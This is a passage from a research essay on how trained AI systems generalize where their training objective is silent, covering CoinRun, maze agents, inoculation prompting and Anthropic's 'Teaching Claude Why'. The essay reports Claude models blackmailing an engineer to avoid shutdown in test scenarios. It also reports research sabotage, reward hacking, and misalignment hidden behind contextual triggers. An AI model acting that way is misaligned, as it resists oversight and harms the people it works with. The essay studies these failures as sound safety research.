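The second formula gives each output $o$ the score of the best internal option that leads to it. For example, an agent at a junction might give 5 to turning left to reach a red key, 1 to turning left into a dead end, and 4 to turning right to reach a blue door. The formula then gives left 5 and right 4. If $u^*$ gives left 0 and right 1, the two functions rank the turns in opposite orders. We can compare them without a type mismatch because both score outputs.

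This is a good repair, and it shows that the original problem lies in the tasks that $\nu$ excludes. Training scores systems by $f$, which doesn't determine $u^*$. If two mazes are equally common in $\nu$, we can add 3 to every output in one and subtract 3 from every output in the other without changing $f$ for any system. This is harmless because the best output in each maze stays the same. But a junction with a blue door has probability 0 in $\nu$, so we can also swap the values of left and right there without changing $f$. The commenter believes $u^*$ exists because gradient descent evaluates outputs on tasks from $\nu$, but that reason doesn't apply to a task that $\nu$ excludes.

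Another suggestion, from the comments on the post, is to imagine the same network with a different goal $g'$ and ask whether it would score better on $f$. If so, its present goal isn't fully aligned with $f$. This test doesn't need $u^*$, but it does require a goal that we could cleanly remove from the network. In mazes where all the doors are red, replacing the goal "red" with "door" doesn't change the score, so the test doesn't count either goal as misaligned.

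### Acceptable behaviour instead of a match

People who want to keep the idea of a match have to say which things should match. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* distinguishes two versions. Inner alignment requires the mesa-objective, the criterion inside the model, to equal the base objective. Objective robustness requires the behavioural objective, the goal the model appears to pursue, to equal the base objective. Hubinger emphasises inner alignment because he thinks the worst failures come from systems that pursue a bad objective on purpose.

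The behavioural objective is also hard to determine. If we infer it from everything the model would ever do, and assume the model acts optimally, then a robot that keeps driving into walls has the goal of driving into walls and can't fail at it. To correct for the robot's mistakes, we need to know which of its actions are mistakes. And many goals fit a finite record of behaviour.

Rohin Shah prefers to focus on generalization, asking whether the objective rewarded the behaviour people wanted *in training* and whether the trained model then "generalizes acceptably". Neither question refers to the training objective's value at a blue door or requires the model to contain a goal. Shah describes the two criteria as strong performance in normal situations and acceptable behaviour in all situations.

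An acceptability standard can be much less detailed than a reward function. Suppose a delivery robot finds that its customer has moved to the hospital. It could leave the parcel at the door, take it back to the depot or carry it to the hospital. The developers may accept any of these without ranking them or deciding which one the training reward "really" favoured. They do have to rule out harmful actions, such as pushing a toddler off the steps, but nearly every reading of the job excludes those.

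The standard still needs a source. A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* notes that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no agent can do very well off-distribution unless something limits the situations it may meet. The same holds if the standard varies instead. Suppose that at a blue door and at a red key, exactly one action is acceptable, either approaching or staying away. This allows four possible standards. Any fixed policy is acceptable in both places under one standard, in one place under two, and in neither under the fourth. Averaged over the four standards, every policy does equally well.

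So "acceptable in all situations" means nothing until somebody specifies what is acceptable and which situations count. A more modest version covers only the situations that occur before the next round of training. The commenter also wonders whether a capable agent should recognise unfamiliar situations and fail gracefully. Stopping is a reasonable default for a robot on a pavement but not on a level crossing, so somebody has to decide in advance that it should do something else there.

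The texts, intentions and evaluators considered as ways to extend the training rewards are also the obvious candidates for setting a standard of acceptable behaviour. Most of their problems remain, but a standard doesn't have to match the training rewards. The designers' intentions failed as an extension because they conflicted with those rewards wherever evaluators had approved faulty programs by mistake. Developers can hold a model to a standard of acceptable behaviour while admitting that some of the rewards were wrong.

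## What do trained models do where their objective was silent?

A developer who has chosen a standard of acceptable behaviour still has to find out whether a model will meet it. Researchers study this by training a model on rewards that fit several goals, then putting it in a situation where those goals require different actions. In many of these experiments, a program could have computed a reward for the new situation, so the objective was silent only in the sense that the model never received that reward.

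### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent fetches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Each agent started on the left, had to get past enemies and obstacles, and received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. This happened regardless of the random seed used in training.

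Success rates can hide this behaviour, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down forever and ignored the coin to its left.

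A few informative training levels can change what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, their agent went for coins anywhere. But agents don't always drop a goal as soon as it stops reliably earning rewards. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where it could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, although by then going to the corner often failed to earn the reward.

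"Get to the end" could mean reaching the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and it went through and kept going right every time. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides updates to the agent's behaviour. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. A single training run on a single set of rewards had produced two different rules for new levels, neither of which involved the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

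In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The correct reward in these levels is clear, because the program still rewards only opening chests. The agents had learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward and had been scarce in training.

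### Fifty networks with the same test score

The CoinRun agents all resolved the ambiguity in the same way, but this doesn't always happen. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on test data from the training distribution. They trained one type of image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed.

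On ordinary test pictures the fifty networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks picked at random gave different answers for about 51% of these, compared with about 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

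The spread matters more here than the drop in the average. Several rules fit the training pictures about equally well, and the seed determined which one each network learned. If the pictures had favoured one wrong rule, all fifty networks should have learned it and failed in the same way. The same happened with ten models for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina. They performed similarly on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but their accuracy varied more on a fifth type, and two differed markedly in how well their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease.

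Everyone agrees on how to label a pixelated spaniel, so these experiments are about what the trained model does, not what its objective means. The CoinRun and ImageNet results show two possibilities. The learning method may be biased strongly enough to resolve an ambiguity the same way every time, or so weakly that the outcome depends on chance. A developer who trains a single model can't tell which has happened.

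### One object in training, two in the test

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such ambiguities on a much larger scale. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes, which they see as small colour pictures. Each maze in the main experiment contains a single goal object, such as a red cross, which the agent has 200 steps to reach. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps, with a new maze for each episode.

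The goals come in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the red or black objects. They left out blue goals in this stage because the results would mirror those for red ones. The 12 agents with one stage of training and the 96 with two make up the 108 agents in the main analysis.

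Each test maze contained two objects, and the agent could reach either. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That made 24 objects and $24\cdot 23/2 = 276$ pairs, and each pair served as one evaluation environment. Each agent played 27,600 episodes, 100 with each pair.

An agent trained only on red crosses now has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross. Its training rewards are consistent with pursuing red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object at all. Even if the agent valued both objects, the rewards wouldn't determine how it ranks them, because no training maze offered a choice. It could have behaved erratically.

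In fact the agents' choices were quite orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 200 points, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B also leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400, and the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test the fit, Brown and Young computed an agent's 24 scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would favour in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

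That average excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. It also includes about 190 other agents whose training mazes contained a second, worthless object in at least one stage. More importantly, it measures how consistent an agent's choices are with one another. Predicting a choice this way requires first observing many of the agent's other choices in the new mazes.

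### Shape, colour and earlier goals

The agents generally followed shape more than colour, but this varied with the goal they were trained on. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest. The walls were black, which may be why agents trained on black objects relied on shape.

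In Langosco and colleagues' maze with a yellow gem and a red line, by contrast, the agent trained on yellow lines usually followed colour. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way. The rewards did not favour colour over shape in either experiment, so the difference must come from the networks, the pictures or the details of training. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used, to classify by shape. The red diamonds show that this tendency guarantees little in a particular case.

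The agents' preferences also depended on their earlier training. Agents trained in two stages generally kept preferences from the first stage instead of pursuing only their latest goal. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. The mazes in the second stage contained neither, so nothing in that stage trained the agent out of these preferences.

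An earlier goal could also keep an agent from learning a new preference. After an agent had learned to go for red things by training on red diamonds, Brown and Young trained it on red crosses. It came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. The order of two goals could therefore make a large difference if they shared a colour or shape, but it mattered little otherwise.

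### Predicting the choice from the training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting such outcomes, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape in the test. These determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value $v$ of an object is the sum of the two. With only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = e^v/(1+e^v)$ and otherwise runs out of time. The method then simulates training on these few numbers. It adjusts them step by step to increase

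$$J = \sigma(v_g) + \tau\,h\big(\sigma(v_g)\big)$$

where $v_g$ is the value of the goal object and $h$ is the entropy, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The second term prevents the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and the adjustments stop when $v_g = 1/\tau$. Brown and Young's best estimate of $\tau$ was 0.698, which corresponds to a final value of 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%.

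In the simplest version, where training on one feature never directly affects the value of another, each stage comes down to a single rule. If $u_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $g$ contains the goal's colour and shape, then for each feature in $g$

$$u_i \;\leftarrow\; u_i + \frac{k_i}{\sum_{j\in g}k_j}\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}-\sum_{j\in g}u_j\Big)$$

The bracket is the gap between the goal's current value and its final value. Training closes this gap, and the two features share the increase in proportion to their salience $k_i$, which measures how quickly the network picks up on a feature. Suppose the final value is 1.5, all features start at 0, and the saliences are 1 for red and blue, 0.5 for diamonds and 2 for crosses:

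| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the second row, training on red diamonds raises red to 1.00 and diamond to 0.50. When the goal changes to a red cross, that object is already worth 1.00, which leaves a gap of only 0.50. The cross feature gets two thirds of that gap and ends at 0.33, compared with 1.00 for an agent that had no earlier goal. Reversing the order leaves the cross feature at 1.00. In the last row, the two goals have no feature in common, so the second stage doesn't change the values from the first. A blue diamond and a red cross are both worth 1.50 to this agent. Offered both, it would reach each about 45% of the time, although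 its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

Brown and Young point out that this resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals, which predicts an effect called blocking. If a light already leads an animal to expect food, the animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

In their full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of others. The model has 57 fitted parameters in total for all 298 agents. It predicted the favoured object correctly in 88% of clear-cut cases, or 79% on a measure that excludes episodes in which an agent reached neither object. These figures are for agents whose data were also used to fit the model, but its predictions were almost as accurate for training histories left out of the fit. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. Brown and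 Young measured the error of these predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions. The full model scored 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the latest goal and 0.378 for assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes.

A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full one across the whole dataset, so order accounts for little of the overall variation, though it matters a lot for goals that share a feature. The experiments used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, but D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks are a reason to want repeated runs as well.

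Even a perfect forecast of these choices wouldn't settle which of them were correct. Suppose the method predicts that an agent trained on red crosses will choose the blue cross over the red ring. If an agent's predictable behaviour were the correct extension of its rewards, the same rewards would mean "cross" for this agent and might mean "red" for one that favours colour, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did. It would also follow that no agent could misgeneralize predictably, yet the CoinRun agents seem to have done so. Brown and Young don't need to take a position on this, because they describe the agents' preferences without calling any of them mistaken.

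### The same answers after a different instruction

Brown and Young's networks started from random parameters. A language model is pretrained before it is trained on a reward, so what it learns from the reward may depend on what it already associates with the rewarded behaviour.

An example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave worse in general. Models that learn to write insecure code, for instance, become more likely to express hostility to humans. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) that the same can happen when a model learns to exploit flawed rewards in realistic training environments. They also found that the wider misalignment depended on whether the instructions presented such exploits as acceptable, even though the rewarded behaviour was the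 same.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, isolated this effect in supervised training, where a model learns to imitate given answers instead of receiving rewards. They rewrote correct solutions to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these solutions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when it answered ordinary questions on other subjects. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English, but still often in capitals. Trained with an instruction about capitals instead, and again tested without it, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

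The same method limited emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on three separate datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model misaligned more broadly. Beginning every training example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, though the model still learned the narrow habit.

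Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the answers less surprising. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of replying in Spanish to an English question, and a 95% chance when instructed to. The loss for a Spanish reply is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. For a simple choice between two languages, the pressure to change is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the reply, so it is about twenty times stronger without the instruction (0.99 versus 0.05). With the instruction, the model can reproduce the training answers almost without changing, so training puts little pressure on it to reply in Spanish in general.

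This can also be seen as a case like the blue door. Once every training prompt contains the instruction, a prompt without it is off-distribution. The training answers then fit both "reply in Spanish" and "reply in Spanish when told to", and the two rules differ only on prompts without the instruction, which are the ones the test uses. Adding the instruction didn't change which answers counted as correct, but it meant that the training data no longer covered ordinary prompts, and on those the model followed its earlier habits.

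The content of the instruction matters, however. In the experiments with insecure code, neither a meaningless string of characters nor a bland sentence about writing code for users had a protective effect, so the model doesn't simply link a new habit to whatever text comes first. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association. The words around an answer therefore affect what the model learns from it, depending on what those words already mean to the model.

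### Behaviour that comes back

A model that doesn't show a trait by default may still have it. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, even though the prompts hadn't appeared in training and didn't ask for anything malicious. They call this result mysterious.

A later study, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), looked for what such prompts have in common. It compared a model's internal activity just before it responds with its activity in the inoculated training context. The more similar the two were, the more strongly the prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour. This internal similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than any similarity in wording or meaning between the prompt and the inoculation. The study covered two behaviours in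 two sizes of one model family, and it didn't establish that the internal similarity causes the behaviour to return. The results suggest that whether a prompt lies "outside training" depends partly on how the model represents it, which developers can't judge from the text.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the same concern about common interventions in general, which can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. In February 2026 Riché and a co-author argued that such conditional learning also confounds the reported results of inoculation prompting. If a model rarely behaves badly on plain test questions, it could have never acquired the trait, or it could have acquired it only for prompts that look like its training prompts.

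*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning, testing ordinary inoculation prompts against an alternative that uses special documents in an earlier stage of training. The prompts prevented misalignment more effectively in runs that trained on two tasks together. Misalignment rose in all the models when the researchers appended a set of instructions to every test question. The increase was largest in models without any inoculation, considerable in those trained on the special documents, and very small in those with inoculation prompts.

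Across repeated runs in this study, the models' ability to follow instructions, which the training was meant to improve, rose steadily and by similar amounts. But misalignment varied so much between random seeds that an average over the runs would combine qualitatively different outcomes. As with the fifty image classifiers, the differences appeared in behavior that training hadn't scored, so a developer who measured only instruction following could not have told the runs apart.

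### Refusing with and without a reason

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a failure of this kind in its models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers came to think that the main cause was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with users, while in these scenarios the model worked on its own with software tools. They believe that in such unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they cite tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than "Claude".

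They first tried to fix this by training on scenarios very similar to those in the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant has an unethical way to achieve its goal and doesn't take it. Average misbehaviour over three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the responses with an instruction encouraging the assistant to think about ethics and transparency, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant still turned down the unethical option in every example, but now tended to explain why. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

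A grader who checked only whether the assistant refused would have given both sets of examples full marks. The loss in supervised training depends on every word, so the two sets were strictly different training data. But describing the objective as "reward the assistant for refusing" leaves out whatever caused the difference between 15% and 3%.

One of the instructions that Kutasov and colleagues tried had the opposite effect to inoculation. It describes an assistant that stops at nothing to achieve its goals. When they placed it before exemplary responses during training, misbehaviour in the test fell further than it did without the instruction. We would expect this from Tan and colleagues' account, because good conduct is surprising after such an instruction, so the model has to change more to reproduce it.

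Another dataset resembled the test less but needed far fewer tokens. In it, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, a level that took some 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios to reach. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to match the constitution that Anthropic has written for it. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

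Training on the advice also led to better scores on a broader automated assessment that neither dataset was built to match. Models trained on the test-like scenarios improved mainly on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included such scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.5's did not. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the original test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so measuring only blackmail would have badly misled a developer.

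Other changes to the training data also carried over. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories related to blackmail. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The model then improved faster on the test scenarios. Improvements from the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

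Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Their tests also cover a limited range of situations. Still, the results show that developers can influence behaviour far from the training examples in a direction they choose. The effect would have been just as systematic if the stories about AIs had made Claude reliably more ruthless. The researchers could call the result an improvement because they judged it by the constitution and the widely shared view that blackmail is wrong, neither of which depended on how the training happened to generalize.

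Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training still often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the more obvious kind of training fixed little beyond the test itself. But it suggests that methods that generalize broadly remain the exception. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, now spends much of its time tracing the causes of misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. It also aims to predict how a given course of training will affect a model's alignment. Brown and Young can make this kind of prediction, within limits, for agents in a maze with two coloured objects.

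## Can developers settle the ambiguity?

Even if developers can predict that an agent will go for the blue cross, they still have a problem if they wanted it to go for the red ring. They can change the training so that the agent learns what they meant, or limit how much depends on what it learned.

### Adding the missing cases

Developers can address the ambiguity by adding blue doors and red keys to the training mazes and assigning rewards as they intend. One rewarded blue door and one unrewarded red key eliminate three of the four rules that fit the red-door mazes. The objective then has a value in both cases because the developers supplied it, but changing the agent's behavior can take many more examples.

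In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels made a large difference. In one game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough.

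Developers can also influence generalization without rewarding new cases, for instance by using inoculation prompts or training on principles. When they do add cases, graders can use a written specification to decide how to reward them. But developers can only add cases that somebody has thought of, and the developers of the pull-request system are unlikely to have thought of a farm with captive programmers.

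### Searching for mazes by regret

A program can do part of this search by looking for mazes in which the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret. For a policy $\pi$ in a maze $m$, with a reward function $R$, it is

$$G^R(\pi;m) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';m) - V^R(\pi;m)$$

If the best route to the cheese earns 0.8 and the mouse's route earns 0.1, the mouse's regret is the difference, 0.7. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the regret is also 0. A program that selected mazes for low returns instead of high regret could fill the training with these unsolvable mazes, which teach the mouse nothing about cheese.

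Standard training maximizes expected return over a fixed distribution of mazes $\Lambda$. Minimax expected regret looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst maze that an adversary can find:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\Lambda}\big[V^R(\pi;m)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\pi\;\max_m\; G^R(\pi;m)$$

The difference matters because training rarely finds exactly the best policy. Suppose training stops within a tolerance of 0.01 of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may well stop with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard training permits this outcome whenever the proportion of mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no greater than the tolerance.

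They also prove that minimax regret rules it out. One possible policy takes the best route in every maze, so its worst regret is 0. Any policy whose worst regret is within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze the adversary can choose, and therefore in any mixture of those mazes after deployment.

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a stock of mazes with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Trained this way, the mouse learned to go for the cheese when only 1% of the mazes placed it away from the corner. The most advanced version also made small edits to the stored mazes and could calculate the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games tested, even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative.

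Current methods still fail in some cases. An adversary that only replays old mazes can't use an informative maze that never came up, although moving the cheese can create one. Estimating regret is harder because nobody can usually calculate the best possible return outside toy games. The standard estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has earned in that maze.

This estimate worked poorly in a game with keys and chests, where the informative mazes had many keys and few chests. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, the estimate understates its regret by two chests, and the adversary is unlikely to choose that maze. In this game, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

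Regret also requires a reward function that already covers the new mazes. In the maze with a blue door and a red key, walking to the key has high regret if the program rewards doors, and walking to the door has high regret if it rewards red things. In either case, the adversary would find this maze and training would correct the agent. Developers therefore have to choose how the reward function extends to new mazes before they can use minimax regret to get a model to follow it.

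### Treating the written reward as evidence

Developers may prefer not to commit to one extension. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that treats its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If $w^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde w$ the written one and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

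$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value under } w^* \text{ of what the robot does in } \tilde M \text{ when given } \tilde w\big]\Big)$$

The number $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one.

Suppose a robot has to cross a training area with grass but no lava. It can cross two squares of grass or take a detour with a time penalty of 1. The penalty per square is either 1 or 0 for grass and either 10 or 0 for lava, which makes four possible rewards. The robot initially treats them as equally likely. The designer, who hasn't thought about lava, writes a reward with a penalty of 1 for grass and 0 for lava. To simplify the arithmetic, let $\beta=1$ and assume the robot always takes the best route under the reward it is given.

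If grass really costs 1, the two rewards that charge for grass lead to the detour, with a true value of −1, and the other two lead across the grass, with a true value of −2. The probability that the designer writes this particular reward is then $e^{-1}/(2e^{-1}+2e^{-2})$, or about 0.37. If grass is really free, crossing it has a true value of 0, and the probability is $e^{-1}/(2e^{-1}+2)$, or about 0.13. The robot's beliefs change as follows:

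| Possible true reward | Before reading the written reward | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 10 | 25% | 37% |
| Grass costs 1, lava is free | 25% | 37% |
| Grass is free, lava costs 10 | 25% | 13% |
| Grass is free, lava is free | 25% | 13% |

The robot now assigns a fairly high probability to grass carrying a penalty. Its estimate for lava hasn't changed, because the value the designer gave lava made no difference to anything the robot could do in the training area.

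After deployment, the robot can increase its reward by 3 by crossing one square of lava. If lava carries a penalty of 10, crossing leaves the robot 7 worse off, so a robot that plans for the worst reward function it still considers possible goes around. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee this. If the robot had started with only a 10% belief that the penalty is 10, the expected penalty would be 1, less than the gain of 3, and a robot that maximized expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with worst-case planning.

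In their experiments, this robot mostly avoided lava in small grid worlds, even when the designer had no label for lava and the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output, which labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to find a simple formula on the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned from those labels, and work out how uncertain the formula was. In another test, two sensors' readings had always matched in training but differed for lava, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

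Worst-case planning also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as an unfamiliar square that contains a pot of gold. And the true reward, or something close to it, has to be among the candidates. If the robot records terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, there may be no simple formula on those three numbers that expresses what the designer wants. The method leaves the value of lava uncertain and changes how the robot acts under that uncertainty. It also gives up the assumption that a robot behaves well if it matches the written reward.

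### Asking a person

A robot that can identify what it is unsure about can ask a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. Some demonstrations pass close to a laptop and others don't. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. If the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop at all, the demonstrations are equally consistent with any level of importance it might have.

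The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names such a feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, these requests improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot asked for more demonstrations without explaining why, or after showing what it had learned so far, the learned reward got slightly worse.

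These effects are small, and in the human study the robot always named the right feature. The robot also needs a list of features to start from. In simulations, a language model shortened that list to the features a typical person would care about, so the result depends on the language model's interpretation of the task.

For classifiers, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, generate the competing rules directly. They train one network with several output heads, each of which has to label the training pictures correctly. On unlabelled pictures from the new setting, they penalise the heads if one head's answers help predict another's. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. Rewarding plain disagreement wouldn't work as well, because a head that always contradicts another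 can use the same feature. A person labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developers keep the head that agrees with those labels most often.

In one test, all the water birds in the training pictures were on water and all the land birds were on land. In the group of new pictures where it did worst, the chosen head got 82.4% right, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Letting a person choose between those two networks raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned much the same rule. In tests of this kind, four labels from the new setting helped more than 128 labels did with two rival methods.

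When developers label a picture on which the heads disagree, the label gives the objective a value for that picture and helps select the model. But developers need pictures of the new situation in advance, and the heads reveal only the ambiguities on which they differ. If one head had learned "door" and the other "red", they would disagree about a blue door, and developers would be asked to label it. Both heads would agree about a red door that opens onto a cliff, so developers would not be asked about it.

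### Reward models with a common mistake

Developers can also compare several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three language tasks, varying only the random seeds. The largest models for judging summaries agreed with people in 71.4% of held-out comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of just 0.8 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Agreement between reward models fell further once a language model had trained against one of them.

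So the preference data did not determine the reward for many outputs, and reward models trained from different seeds scored those outputs differently. Combining the scores of five reward models made training more robust, especially if their pretraining seeds also differed. Some errors remained because all five models made them. Language models trained for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, those trained for quality produced summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats.

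The variance of the average score shows why more models may not help. If $J$ judges each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, then the error of their average has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

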